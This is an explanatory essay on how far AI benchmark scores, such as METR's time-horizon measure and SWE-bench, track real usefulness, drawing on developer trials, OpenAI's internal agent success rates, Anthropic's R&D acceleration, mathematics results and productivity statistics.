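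In a January revision, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for the model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too cautious, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally because few of the tasks were still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

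The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. In the January version, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend.

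A more basic objection is that human time may be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in earlier years may have come from models crossing this easier range, which the latest models are well past.

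METR did not present the horizon as a measure of economic value. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), said it was unclear how the rapid gains corresponded to real-world impact.

### Developers and maintainers

METR directly tested how AI affects developers' work in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent.

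This result is now mostly of historical interest, because the developers used early-2025 models and knew their code unusually well. It is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

A follow-up that began in August 2025 had more than 50 developers and 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI (range 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took 4 percent less (range 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both ranges include zero change. But many developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks where AI helped most. METR thought the true speed-up was larger and began to redesign the experiment.

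METR's newer study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and some form of AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot, and a program's running time is very easy to measure, but the result does show that a newer model can save skilled people a lot of time.

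Other studies examined whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified uses real faults in open-source software and counts a fix as successful if the software then passes a set of tests. In a METR study from early 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, for reasons such as poor code quality and breaking project conventions (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026).

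For the 2024 and 2025 models METR studied, SWE-bench scores overstated the share of usable fixes roughly twofold. METR accounted for the fact that maintainers also reject some human work. But the agents could not revise their code after criticism, as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected fixes may have needed only small changes. The rejection rate for current models could also be quite different.

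### What OpenAI's agents finish

The most detailed evidence on current agents comes from one of the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed tasks for its researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

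| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's curve to the October figures, using a task near the middle of each band, gives a time horizon of about 2.2 hours. Several months earlier, METR had estimated 12 hours for the best public models. The benchmark therefore overstated, by a factor of at least five, how long a task agents could finish in OpenAI's own work.

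The growth rates agree much better. The same calculation implies that OpenAI's horizon grew three- to sevenfold between March and October, depending on the band and the steepness of the curve. This is equivalent to doubling every two and a half to four and a half months, compared with a little over four months in METR's data. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do. Part of the increase could come from easier requests, but if researchers gave agents harder work as they came to trust them, the true improvement was larger than the measured increase.

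The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a bleaker conclusion from much of the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares figures for the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. A forecast based on METR's trend gave 26.7 hours for the best model in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. But the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from other benchmarks. METR's measured value in May was 1.5 hours, about 7.5 times OpenAI's figure, so most of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, agents may attempt much longer tasks without becoming reliable enough to work unsupervised.

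Success also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The low rate is surprising because these models are supposed to be good at writing code, and a program can test the result. A likely explanation is that this code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on particular hardware, while most benchmark tasks are self-contained.

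Agents can still be useful when they don't work alone. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. By mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities.

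### Faster progress at Anthropic

If agents do useful research, companies that rely on them should improve their models faster. In November 2026 METR concluded that this was happening at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times.

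This is strong evidence that agents are useful at Anthropic, but it doesn't fully test whether benchmark scores track usefulness. The main public figure, a 1.9-fold increase in the pace of progress, comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. The index would also rise faster if scores had become easier to raise without making models more useful.

METR also had access to internal data on training and interviews with staff, which could help rule this out. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check how much METR's conclusion depends on benchmarks.

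The amount of code a company writes can be a poor measure of its research progress. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a model in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only double their output, as in Amdahl's law. A company that writes far more than twice as much code as before must either be getting less from each line or using code in place of other work, for example by testing ideas instead of debating them.

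### New results in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of rising benchmark scores coming with valuable work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the new model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI also said that an earlier model of its own had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The answer to an open problem could not have leaked beforehand, and mathematicians want such problems solved.

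In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That is a success rate of about 9 percent, far below the FrontierMath score, which came from a different model. Once again the benchmark was a good guide to the direction of progress but not to the success rate on real work.

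Failed attempts are also less of a problem in mathematics than in most work, because a computer can check a formal proof completely and mathematicians can discard the failures. An engineer who gets nine bad designs for every good one may have to build or test all ten.

### Sales, productivity and slow adoption

Customers are spending much more on these models. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Businesses don't usually increase spending that fast on a tool that doesn't work for them, though some of the growth comes from new customers who are still trying it out.

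National statistics show much less. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour at US businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI.

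At that level of adoption, even very capable AI would be hard to detect in economy-wide productivity figures. Suppose the businesses using AI employ a quarter of all workers, and AI halves the time spent on tasks that used to fill a tenth of those workers' hours. That would save 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.25 percent, of the economy's working hours, probably spread over several years. So weak productivity growth can't show whether AI is less capable than its scores suggest or whether most firms have hardly begun to use it.

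OpenAI's researchers are a better test because they have adopted agents about as fully as anyone. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Slow adoption therefore doesn't explain why agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks there.

### Work that depends on judgement

Scores are least informative about work that has no clear right answer. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned at the time, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another,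 models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results. An employee has to meet that standard on most tasks, so a model could fail this test and still be a great help to the staff.

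Buyers can therefore rely on scores most when results are easy to check completely, as with formal proofs or making a program run faster. For programming in large existing systems and for AI research, rising scores are good evidence that agents are becoming more useful, but they overstate how much agents can finish alone, by a factor of five or more in OpenAI's case. Before relying on a model to choose what to work on or judge whether an argument is sound, buyers should test it on their own work.
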